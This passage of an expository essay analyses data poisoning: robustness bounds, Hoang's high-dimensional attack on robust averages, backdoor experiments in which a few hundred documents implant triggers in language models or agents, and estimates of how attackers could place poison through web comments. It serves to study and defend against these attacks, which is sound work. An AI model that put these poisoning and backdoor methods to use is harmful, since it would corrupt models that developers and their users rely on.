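Computing time is also a serious obstacle. The estimator above has to compare an astronomical number of groups. Filtering avoids that search, but it still has to process a billion vectors with a trillion entries each, or 10²¹ numbers, and these change at every training step. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) reports a similar problem for methods that must protect against both malicious users and leaks of private data. The theoretically best methods require too much computation to run in practice, and adding noise for privacy makes the fast ones considerably less accurate. The same paper notes that training reduces to mean estimation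 under standard assumptions of convexity or smoothness, so conclusions about deep networks also depend on those assumptions.

### What if attackers choose the direction?

Attackers do not have to spread out when honest users do. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024), by a co-author of the 2022 paper, bases a theorem on this point. The theorem covers linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs, and logistic regression, which uses such a sum to predict one of two labels. It assumes H honest records and P poisoned ones, with honest inputs that have no preferred direction.

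When the dimension d is large, the gradient of one honest record is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, so each honest record contributes little useful information. An attacker can choose a record whose gradient points exactly in the direction of the attack. That record can therefore have about √d times as much influence in the attacker's direction as an honest record has in the correct one.

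Hoang shows that this defeats two common robust rules, the geometric median and the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. For the geometric median, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses any target model.
2. The attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them exactly as the target model would. If training ever reaches the target, these records have zero gradient there.
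3. Each honest record pulls the geometric median away from zero with a force of 1. These forces point in many directions and mostly cancel, so their sum is at most about 12H/√d.
4. The P records at zero can hold the median there against a total force of up to P.

The median therefore stays at zero if P is at least about 12H/√d. With a margin for random variation, the condition becomes

d ≥ 169H²/P².

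If there is one poisoned record for every 100 honest ones, the attack works for models with more than about 1.7 million parameters. Collecting more data does not help if the proportion of poisoned records stays the same. Hoang's calculations suggest that models trained in highly adversarial settings, such as language processing and content recommendation, should not have more than billions of parameters.

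The theorem shows that training would stay at the attacker's target if it arrived there, but not that it would get there from its usual starting point. In its main form, the theorem also requires at least 6,272·d·log d honest records, which is about 150 billion for d = 1.7 million parameters. Hoang's variant for smaller datasets instead requires a minimum number of poisoned records.

More importantly, the theorem does not show that the honest model cannot be found. In linear regression with exact labels and Gaussian inputs, which the theorem covers, the honest model fits every honest record perfectly. Any other model fits at most the poisoned records and d − 1 honest ones. When honest records greatly outnumber both poisoned records and parameters, choosing the model that fits the most records exactly therefore finds the honest one. That search may take far too long, and it fails when labels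 contain noise. But it shows that in this case the data still contain enough information to defeat the attack, so the weakness lies in the two robust rules. Hoang leaves open whether the theorem extends to all robust averages.

In Hoang's experiments, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean also failed, although the theorem does not cover them. With 5,000 honest records, two poisoned ones were enough to seriously damage linear regression with a trimmed mean. On two standard sets of small images, adding parameters first improved a simple classifier and then made it worse, even when at most 1 percent of the data was poisoned. In simulations with synthetic data, the best model size fell as the number of poisoned records rose. These results are direct evidence of a trade-off between a model's capacity and its security, at least under these attacks. However, the attackers sent false gradients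 at every step, which people who post text before training cannot do.

For neural networks, Hoang argues only informally that a classifier may become vulnerable when d exceeds H²/P² times the number of possible labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. A language model's labels are the words and word fragments it can choose from, perhaps 100,000 of them. With one poisoned record per thousand honest ones, the threshold would be about 10¹¹ parameters. Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher, because gradients in a real network do have preferred directions. Grouping the data by source should raise it further, since the combined gradient of many honest records is more informative than the gradient of one, but this is also a conjecture.

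### Bad data from honest users

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that their theorem is too optimistic. It treats the average of the honest users as the goal, but authentic users write hate speech and repeat misinformation, and disinformation campaigns like and share the authentic posts that suit them. A model could therefore reproduce the honest average perfectly and still behave badly. It could also neglect subjects that honest users neglect, such as COVID-19 in March 2020, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues believe deserved more attention than it received.

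This objection is persuasive, but it concerns what a model should learn, so a better estimator of the honest average would not answer it. A developer has to decide which text is worth imitating. That decision can also weaken the poisoning bound, because an attacker gains nothing by imitating abusive honest users if the developer rejects abusive text regardless of who wrote it.

Another objection is that fake accounts may not remain a minority, because generative AI makes it cheap to run them and write their posts. At f = N/2, the limit Δf/(N − f) equals Δ. A developer could promise the same accuracy by ignoring the data and returning the centre of the ball. If fake accounts reached that share, the poisoning bounds for smaller values of ε would be irrelevant, and the developer would need another way to decide whom to trust.

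Developers filter raw data, fine-tune models on smaller and more reliable datasets, and test the results. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that fine-tuning seems to reduce harm but note that it offers few guarantees. A model may behave well in most situations and still spread disinformation when a user phrases a question unexpectedly. Testing cannot cover every possible question, and according to Google, 15 percent of each day's searches are new.

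Like an outlier detector, a filter that uses only the users' vectors cannot beat the limit, but one built from trusted human judgments might, because they add outside information. El-Mhamdi and colleagues agree that such judgments could help, but argue that no sufficiently large and secure collection of them exists. They also propose certifying the people who supply data.

Attackers can also poison human judgments. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. In one study, attackers needed to poison at least 5 percent of the data, a level the study described as possibly impractical. Another, from 2024, found cases where 1 percent was enough. A developer who knows the people giving feedback may be able to keep attackers below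 these levels, but the figures come from particular attacks, and better ones might need less poisoned data.

These precautions may work even without a guarantee. The lower bound describes the worst case over user populations and attackers, and a particular system may do much better. However, a small lower bound does not show that a system is safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can implant a hidden behaviour in a language model, regardless of the model's size.

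### A limit on guarantees

*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey of threats from language models, repeats the original conclusion in strong terms, summarising El-Mhamdi and colleagues as arguing that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The theorem supports a narrower claim about what a training method can guarantee. For every method, there is some population of honest users and some attack for which the method misses the honest optimum by at least a certain amount. More data does not reduce that amount if the malicious share stays the same.

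For vectors in a ball, the minimum error is Δf/(N − f), so it doubles if the radius doubles, and slightly more than doubles if a small malicious share doubles. When a developer knows only that the honest users' total variance is at most ζ², the minimum error is at least half of ζ√(f/(N − f)), so even a very small malicious share can matter if honest users differ enough. In both cases, a developer can guarantee a smaller error only by reducing the malicious share or ruling out some of the populations that the assumptions allow. A developer who does neither can still build an accurate model that nobody successfully poisons, but can't prove this in advance.

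## Why a negligible share of poison can still implant a behaviour

The unavoidable error in an average tends to zero as the contamination fraction ε does. Poisoned text made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for the largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). If the same share of a platform's ratings were false, the unavoidable error in their average would be about 0.000002σ for Gaussian ratings, and about 0.0006σ if the platform knew only their variance. Yet this amount of poison made the language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

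The experiment is compatible with the bounds because the bounds concern an average over all honest data, whereas the implanted behaviour appears only on inputs that honest data hardly ever contain.

### The experiments with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. This came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model, more than 20 times as many as for the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

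The attack was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

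With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, but this 22-fold difference in share had little effect. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

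Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in the same way. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to these results suggests that the number needed grows extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

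Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow range of backdoors and note that more complex behaviours may need more data. They did not test whether the backdoors survive a realistic version of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a simulated version, 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

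### Results from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and a full course of later training. They poisoned the initial training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was a harmful command that the agent would issue when the trigger appeared.

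The backdoor survived when 0.1 percent of the initial training data was poisoned. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the largest model issued the command in 50.9 percent of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, these figures were 1.8 and 10.5 percent.

But 250 documents were not enough when Hu and colleagues tested five combinations of model size and trigger, once each. After the clean training, none of the agents ever issued the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of prompts.

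The number of poisoned documents alone also did not predict success. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 20.8 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The additional clean text may have diluted the poison. However, the difference could partly be chance, because both figures come from single runs. Three runs of the larger model with 0.1 percent poison had success rates ranging from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

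*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tried to implant a preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Before fine-tuning, the results fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.1 percent poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.01 percent were both trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens. The poison raised the rate at which these models preferred the attacker's company by 18.6 and 17.6 percentage points, respectively.

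Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this effect. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it and the two largest less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. The two studies implanted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither trend is likely to hold for every attack.

The evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned examples can implant a behaviour is good for simple behaviours measured before much further training, but much weaker for complex behaviours in finished products.

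### A feature that only poisoned records have

A small regression problem shows how a fixed number of records can have the same effect in a dataset of any size. Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights that minimise

the sum over all records of (label − prediction)² + λ · (the sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose k poisoned records have label y and a single feature, which equals 1 in those records and 0 in every other record. The weight w of this feature affects only the terms

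k(y − w)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives k(y − w) = λw, and therefore

w = yk/(k + λ).

With k = 250 and λ = 10, the weight is 0.96y. It does not depend on the number of clean records, because a record without the feature contains no information about the feature's weight.

This example illustrates the mechanism but does not represent how a language model trains. The weight is already 0.91y at k = 100, so the example does not explain why 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded. Adding clean records never lowers the weight in the example, whereas Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

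The result also requires the penalty to stay fixed as the dataset grows. If the first term is the average error over N records instead of the sum, the weight becomes yk/(k + λN), which depends on the poisoned share. With λ = 0.00001, 250 poisoned records give a weight of 0.96y in a million records but only 0.02y in a billion.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use this averaged version to study how poison affects performance on clean data. They prove that if the loss is smooth enough, a poisoned share ε moves the parameters by an amount of order ε and raises the honest loss by order ε². The proof requires the honest loss to curve upwards in every direction from its minimum. This requirement fails when a feature appears in no honest record, because changing that feature's weight does not change the honest loss. The weight can therefore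 move a long way even when ε is tiny.

The earlier bounds on training don't rule out an implanted behaviour either. They limit the excess loss on honest data, and a large weight on a feature absent from honest data adds nothing to that loss.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a classifier whose clean inputs also vary in the direction of the trigger. Poisoning a share ε of the training data changes accuracy on clean inputs only by order ε², so testing on clean inputs would barely reveal the attack, even when the classifier mislabels most inputs that contain the trigger. But in this model, the attacker needs a stronger trigger as ε falls. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong for a linear classifier, and about three times as strong for one that learns its own features. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same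 as the share fell, so the theory alone does not explain why they needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents.

Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which a fixed set of poisoned examples had little effect alone but a stronger effect when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The paper's explanation is that when every example is poisoned, a model tends to associate the behaviour with the task rather than the trigger. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

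The ridge example behaves similarly if every record also has a "task" feature equal to 1. With 250 poisoned records and no clean ones, the task and the trigger always occur together, so each gets a weight of 0.49y. If we add 250 clean records with label 0, the task also occurs without the label y, so the trigger's weight rises to 0.93y.

### Contamination within a slice

A slice is any subset of the data, such as all texts that contain a certain phrase or all ratings of one product. If a slice holds k poisoned records and h honest ones, its contamination fraction is k/(k + h), which can be far larger than ε, the fraction for the whole dataset. In the slice of texts that contain a trigger honest people never write, h is 0 and the fraction is 100 percent. No estimator can limit the error once the fraction reaches one half, so it is impossible to infer from the data how an honest text would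 continue after the trigger.

Suppose the ratings platform has a million honest ratings across all its products, and an adversary adds 250 false ones to a single product. The overall contamination fraction is 0.025 percent. The table shows that product's contamination fraction and how far the adversary can move its median rating, assuming large samples of Gaussian ratings with standard deviation 1. The last row treats the whole platform as one slice.

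| Honest ratings in the slice | Contamination fraction | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.0003 |

A guarantee for one product therefore has to use that product's own contamination fraction. The same applies to topics in a language model's training data. An attacker's 250 documents can outnumber the honest ones about a small village, but not those about Paris. Graf and colleagues suggest that languages with little text online may be more exposed for the same reason, although they did not measure this.

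Errors on a small share of inputs hardly affect the average error. For classifiers, the best average error that a deterministic method can guarantee against a replacement adversary is 2ε. At the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, that is about three mistakes per million inputs. If honest people use a phrase in fewer than three texts per million, a classifier could be wrong every time the phrase appears and still meet this guarantee. After training, the attacker can make the phrase appear as often as they like, and an average over honest inputs does not count those cases.

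How a model generalises determines which inputs the poisoned data affects. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, it still refused most of these requests when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. The effect was broader in experiments by Hu and colleagues, whose ordinary trigger was a family of related strings. Strings from this family that had never appeared in the training data worked almost as well as those that had.

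### Attackers who know the target

Theorists study a version of this problem called instance-targeted poisoning, in which the adversary knows the input on which the model will be tested. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, proved two results for classifiers:

- If the number of false records grows more slowly than the dataset, so that ε tends to zero, learning to any desired accuracy remains possible wherever it is possible with clean data.
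- If ε stays fixed as the dataset grows, the adversary can in some cases drive the expected error up to one, which means that the classifier is almost always wrong on the target.

A simple family of classifiers shows how much knowing the target helps. Suppose inputs fall into V groups and a classifier can label each group "spam" or "not spam" independently. The family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, is then V. Let V − 1 of the groups each contain a share 2ε of the honest data, and let the last group contain the rest.

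As in the earlier email example, a replacement adversary can hide the correct label of one small group by relabelling half its records. If the adversary doesn't know the test input, a classifier that guesses that group's label has an average error of about ε.

An adversary who knows the test input attacks whichever small group contains it. The classifier then has to guess whenever the input comes from a small group, which happens with probability 2ε(V − 1). Its expected error is therefore at least about ε(V − 1). With ε = 0.1 percent and V = 101, knowing the target raises the error from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

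With a large sample, no adversary can do much more than this. If the classifier gives every group its majority label, the attack can succeed only in groups that contain at most about 2ε of the data. There are at most V such groups, so the error is at most about 2εV. The best possible error for this family is therefore of order εV, and a more flexible family needs a smaller ε for the same protection. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) studies how well learners with unlimited computing time can do against this attack for general families.

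The first result by Gao and colleagues is compatible with the experiments, even though a fixed 250 documents become a vanishing share of the dataset as it grows. Their theorem shows only that some learning method succeeds, and that method may not be the usual way of training a neural network. The guarantee also applies only to test inputs from the honest distribution, where a trigger that honest people never write has probability zero.

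### Certificates that count poisoned records

Gao and colleagues also show that certification is possible when ε tends to zero. A certificate is a proof that no set of up to k false records could have changed the model's answer to a particular input. Its limit is therefore on the number of poisoned records, not their share.

One method of obtaining certificates uses the same idea as median-of-means. The developer divides the training records into many separate groups, trains a model on each group, and returns the answer that most models give. If each false record can enter only one group, it can change at most one vote.

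Suppose 800 of 1,000 models label a message "spam" and 200 label it "not spam", and each false record can change at most one model's vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap of 600 by two, so 299 false records could not have changed the result. The answer is therefore certified against 250 false records.

The method gets this protection by ignoring rare information. If only 100 honest records mention a fact, at most 100 of the 1,000 models can learn it from the data, and the others may outvote them. This is the same difficulty the developer faces with honest minorities. Each model also trains on only a thousandth of the data, which would make a language model much worse.

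### Can an attacker place enough documents?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) was an early study of whether outsiders could insert chosen content into the datasets used to train large models. It examined two attacks on ten popular datasets. Both exploited the fact that the content of many datasets can change between the time someone checks it and the time a developer downloads it. The paper reported no known real attack of this kind. It proposed defences, and the researchers supplied integrity checks for the most popular download tool.

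According to Souly and colleagues, that study's estimates implied that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, equivalent to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That share of Dolma is more than a thousand times the poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

Developers now rely more on filtered copies of the whole web. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset. They therefore studied public comment sections, which exist on many different sites. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and estimated the chance that a comment would reach the final dataset:

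- 3.4 percent of the pages had comments.
- Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the inserted comments.
- Developers' filters would keep 5.5 percent of the pages with those comments.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they note that sites may have protections against bots that are not visible in stored pages. Other developers' filters may also differ from the ones they tested.

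Processing the text can remove some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues used another model to rewrite the text, as some developers do, gibberish attacks disappeared but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Attackers could not insert poison through advertisements, because the stored pages do not include advertisement text.

The number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned share of 0.1 percent of the largest dataset is roughly 500,000 documents. At a success rate of 0.13 percent per page, placing that many through comments would take nearly 400 million attempts.

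## Which changes in the assumptions lower the unavoidable error

The bounds depend on assumptions about how much of the data an attacker can supply, which records are suspect, what false records can contain, how many answers a method may give and what honest data look like. A developer can try to change any of these. For example, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in a training set can write all of them alone, but would need 25 people if the developer accepted at most ten documents from each verified person. The unavoidable error falls only if the new assumption is true of the system's actual users and attackers.

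### Caps on each person's influence

Suppose 9,000 honest people have one account each on the ratings platform, and ten attackers run 100 accounts each. All answers lie between −1 and +1. With f = 1,000 false accounts among N = 10,000, the limit for answers in a known range, Δf/(N − f), is about 0.11. If the platform counts only one answer per verified person, the attackers have ten answers and the limit falls to about 0.001. Grouping data by account would not lower the limit in this way, because the attackers could open more accounts.

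Attackers may still buy or rent other people's identities. With 80 extra identities they would have 90 answers, and the limit would rise to 0.01. The damage they can do then depends on the price of an identity instead of the price of an account.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a general version of this check, called proof of personhood, which would give every person a single verifiable digital identifier. Existing schemes only approximate this, and most rely on a web of trust, in which people vouch for one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could certify a data provider's expertise.

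Such an identifier reduces privacy. If people use the same one everywhere, anyone with access to the records can link everything they have written. Cryptographic credentials can hide who a person is while proving that they have not registered before, but someone must still check each person at registration. Hiding the name may also not be enough, because writing style alone often reveals an author, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note.

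Identity checks also exclude people who have no documents, have no acquaintances to vouch for them, or will post only anonymously. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 honest users leave because of the check, and their average answer is 0.3 higher than that of the 6,000 who stay. The average of those who stay is then 0.1 below the average of all 9,000. This error is almost as large as the one the ten attackers could cause before the check, and it occurs even if nobody attacks.

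A platform can instead cap each answer. In the survey of repair costs, 99 percent of users reported $0 and 1 percent reported $1,000, so the honest average was either $0 or $10 and no method could guarantee an error below $5. If the platform counts every report above $500 as $500, the honest average after capping is either $0 or $5, and the smallest error a method can guarantee falls to $2.50. But if the reports are honest, people spent $10 on average, and the cap doesn't make that original average any easier to estimate.

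### Sources with different corruption rates

The usual models treat every record as equally suspect, but a platform may know that some sources are more reliable than others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives each record its own probability of being false. The statistician knows these probabilities at least to within a constant factor, and the adversary may choose the false values after seeing the honest ones.

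Suppose all honest values lie in a ball of radius r, and write n(t) for the number of records whose probability of being false is at most t. The best possible squared error is then of order

r² · min over t of [ 1/n(t) + t² ].

The term 1/n(t) is the sampling error, and t² is the effect of contamination. A statistician can attain this rate by choosing the best threshold t, discarding every record with a corruption rate above t, and averaging the rest. Using the discarded records could reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

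For example, a platform might have 10,000 ratings from verified users, 1 percent of them false, and a million from anonymous users, 20 percent of them false. Ratings lie between −1 and +1, so r = 1. Using only the verified ratings gives a squared error of 1/10,000 + 0.01² = 0.0002, or an error of about 0.014. Raising the threshold to include the anonymous ratings gives an error of about 0.2. Ignoring constants, including them reduces the error only if there are fewer than about 25 verified ratings.

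The two-point argument shows why the million anonymous ratings can't improve the estimate, even though 80 percent of them are honest. Suppose each honest user answers −1 or +1, and the platform wants to know whether 49 or 51 percent of them answer +1. If the truth is 49 percent, the attackers answer +1 in 54 percent of the false anonymous records, which brings the total to 50 percent. If the truth is 51 percent, they do so in 46 percent, and the total is again 50 percent. The anonymous ratings therefore contain no information about which is true. Attackers with only 1 percent of the verified ratings cannot make the two cases look the same, so roughly 10,000 verified ratings are enough to tell them apart.

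The theorem assumes that honest users' ratings have the same distribution in every source. If anonymous users hold different opinions from other users, discarding their ratings biases the estimate, just as excluding people who refuse an identity check does. The platform also needs a reliable estimate of each source's corruption rate. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest using past performance, but an attacker can behave well until the platform trusts a source.

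The threshold rule is also optimal, up to constants, for one-dimensional Gaussian data. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, its squared error is on the order of the minimum over t of d/n(t) + t², while the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the rule can't always be best in high dimensions. If a few records are certain to be uncorrupted and most of the others are corrupted, the rule's guarantee gets worse as d grows, although other methods have errors that don't depend on d.

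### Lists of answers and trusted samples

Those methods start by producing a short list of estimates instead of a single one. When at least half of the data are false, no single estimate has a bounded error, but a short list can still contain a good one. The share of the data that is genuine is α = 1 − ε.

A list needs about 1/α candidates. University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) proves this with an example that extends the two-point argument to many points:

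1. Let α = 1/k. The data consist of k equally large Gaussian clusters with variance 1, centred at M, 2M, ..., kM.
2. Any one of the clusters could be the honest data, with the adversary supplying the other k − 1.
3. No number lies closer than M/2 to two of the centres. A list of k − 1 candidates therefore leaves at least one centre with no candidate closer than M/2.
4. If the cluster around that centre is the honest one, every candidate on the list is wrong by at least M/2, and M can be as large as the adversary likes.

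A list of 2/α candidates is enough. To construct it, the statistician picks disjoint groups of αN/2 points, each scattered no more than honest data could be, until no more can be found. There are at most 2/α groups, and their averages form the list. Fewer than half of the honest points remain outside the groups, since otherwise they would form another group. At least one group must therefore contain a reasonable number of honest points, whose average lies fairly close to both the group's average and the honest mean.

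"Fairly close" means within order σ/√α if the honest data have bounded variance, and σ√log(1/α) if they are Gaussian. With 10 percent honest data, the list has at most 20 candidates, and the best of them may be off by about 3.2σ in the bounded-variance case or 1.5σ in the Gaussian case, ignoring constants. A proof from the University of Washington shows that, in high dimensions, no list whose length is a fixed power of 1/α can improve on these orders. The search for groups is slow, but *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives an efficient algorithm that attains the bounded-variance rate up to logarithmic factors.

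The same paper shows how to choose from the list using a small sample of trusted points, checked by hand. For each pair of candidates, the statistician projects the average of the trusted points onto the line through the pair and checks which candidate is closer. The average of k trusted points varies by only σ/√k along any line, whatever the dimension. For well-behaved data, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with k, so a list of m candidates needs only about log m trusted points, or about 3 for 20 candidates. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives crowdsourcing with mostly unreliable respondents as one application.

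Whether the untrusted data help depends on the number of questions. Suppose a platform has 30 trusted users, and 10 percent of its other data are honest. With a million questions, the average of the trusted users' answers is off by about σ√(1,000,000/30), or 183σ, while the best candidate on the list is off by only a few σ. With one question, that average is off by only 0.18σ, so the platform should ignore the list. Up to constant factors, the list is worth using when the number of trusted users is below αd, the honest fraction times the number of questions.

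A longer list can be more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, a list can contain a candidate within any desired distance τ of the true mean if its length is

exp(C · log²(1/α)/τ²)

for some constant C. They also proved that no much shorter list is enough. The length does not depend on the dimension. It can be enormous, though. With 25 percent honest data and τ = 0.1, it is about 10⁸³ if C = 1.

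A trusted sample can select from such a list, even though it is too long for anyone to read, because the number of trusted points needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Here that number is about 19,000, again ignoring constants. Without the untrusted data, a survey with a million questions would need about 100 million trusted users for the same accuracy. This reduction is theoretical for now, because the algorithm by Chen and colleagues needs more untrusted points than the exponential of the list's length. The reduction becomes practical only when the list is very short, which means accepting a much larger error.

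All these methods depend on the trusted sample coming from the same distribution as the honest data. If the sample under-represents a minority, the methods may select the wrong candidate. An attacker can do far more harm by adding records to the trusted sample than by adding the same number to the untrusted data.

Returning a list can make an otherwise unbounded error bounded, but someone with outside information has to choose the final answer from the list. The randomised classifiers discussed earlier instead give one answer at a time and lower the error by at most half.

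### False points with honest noise

The adversary in the two-point argument needs precise control over the values of the false points. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary with less control. Each honest point is the true mean μ plus noise from a distribution D that the statistician knows, and each false point is a centre z chosen by the adversary plus noise from the same D. For example, an attacker might place heaters next to some thermometers in a network but be unable to change the random error in their readings.

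Each data point is then its centre plus noise, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the centres equal μ. If the statistician could remove the noise, they could identify μ as the value that most of the centres share.

Fourier analysis can remove the effect of the noise. The characteristic function of the noise, φ(ω), is the average of e^(2πiωx) over noise values x, and measures how strongly the noise lines up with a wave of frequency ω. Adding noise multiplies the characteristic function of the centres by φ(ω), so dividing the characteristic function of the data by φ(ω) recovers that of the centres. Finite data introduces sampling error, and dividing by a small φ(ω) magnifies it.

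Some frequencies are no use for finding the mean. Moving the mean by v changes the phase of a wave by ωv cycles. If ωv is within about ε of a whole number, the wave is almost back where it started, and the adversary can hide the remaining difference. To achieve an error of τ, the statistician therefore needs the following condition: for every shift v of length at least τ, some frequency ω has ωv at least about ε from every whole number and φ(ω) not close to zero. (In several dimensions, ωv is the inner product of two vectors.)

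Let δ be the size of φ at the best such frequency for the least favourable v. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that d/δ² points are enough, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on ε. Under mild conditions on the noise, even one-dimensional data require a number of points that is at least some fixed power of 1/δ. The table gives their results for three kinds of noise, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. C and c are unknown constants.

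| Noise | Points that are enough | Points required when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | d·exp(C(ε/τ)²) | exp(c(ε/τ)²) |
| Laplace, which has a sharp peak | dε²/τ⁴ | (ε/τ)^(1/2) |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1/τ | (ε/τ)^(1/6) |

For all three, the error tends to zero as the amount of data grows, so there is no unavoidable error. But with Gaussian noise the error shrinks extremely slowly, because the smallest useful frequency is about ε/τ and φ(ω) = exp(−2π²ω²) falls very quickly as ω increases. Solving for τ gives an error of order ε/√log(N/d). Even a billion points per dimension reduce the error to only about a fifth of ε, ignoring constants. With Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 and d = 1, a million points bring it down to about 0.01.

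For some noise distributions, more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level. The paper's example is noise with density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))². Its characteristic function is zero at every frequency above 1, so the statistician cannot recover any information at those frequencies, and an error of order ε remains.

A user who types in false ratings would violate the assumption behind these results, because they can choose each number exactly, including the extra high ratings that make an average of 6 look like 6.28. The Fourier method could then do worse than the median, because dividing by φ(ω) also magnifies any pattern the attacker adds. If φ(ω) is 0.01, a pattern in 1 percent of the data can become as large as the signal from all the honest data.

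The assumption is more plausible when the attacker can't control the noise, as in the thermometer example. It also suits some problems without attackers. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the model to research on testing many hypotheses at once, where the "false" points are measurements of real effects and have the same noise as the rest.

### False entries in honest records

Some attackers can change only part of a record. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who can falsify a share ρ of all the entries in a dataset. If each record has 100 answers, falsifying 1 percent of the entries is enough to change one answer in every record, so discarding every record with a false entry could leave no data.

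For general Gaussian data, limiting the adversary to single entries does not lower the unavoidable error. The adversary can put all the false entries in one question, where they make up a share ρd of the answers. With 100 independent questions and 0.1 percent of entries false, this share is 10 percent, which can shift the question's average answer by on the order of 0.1 standard deviations.

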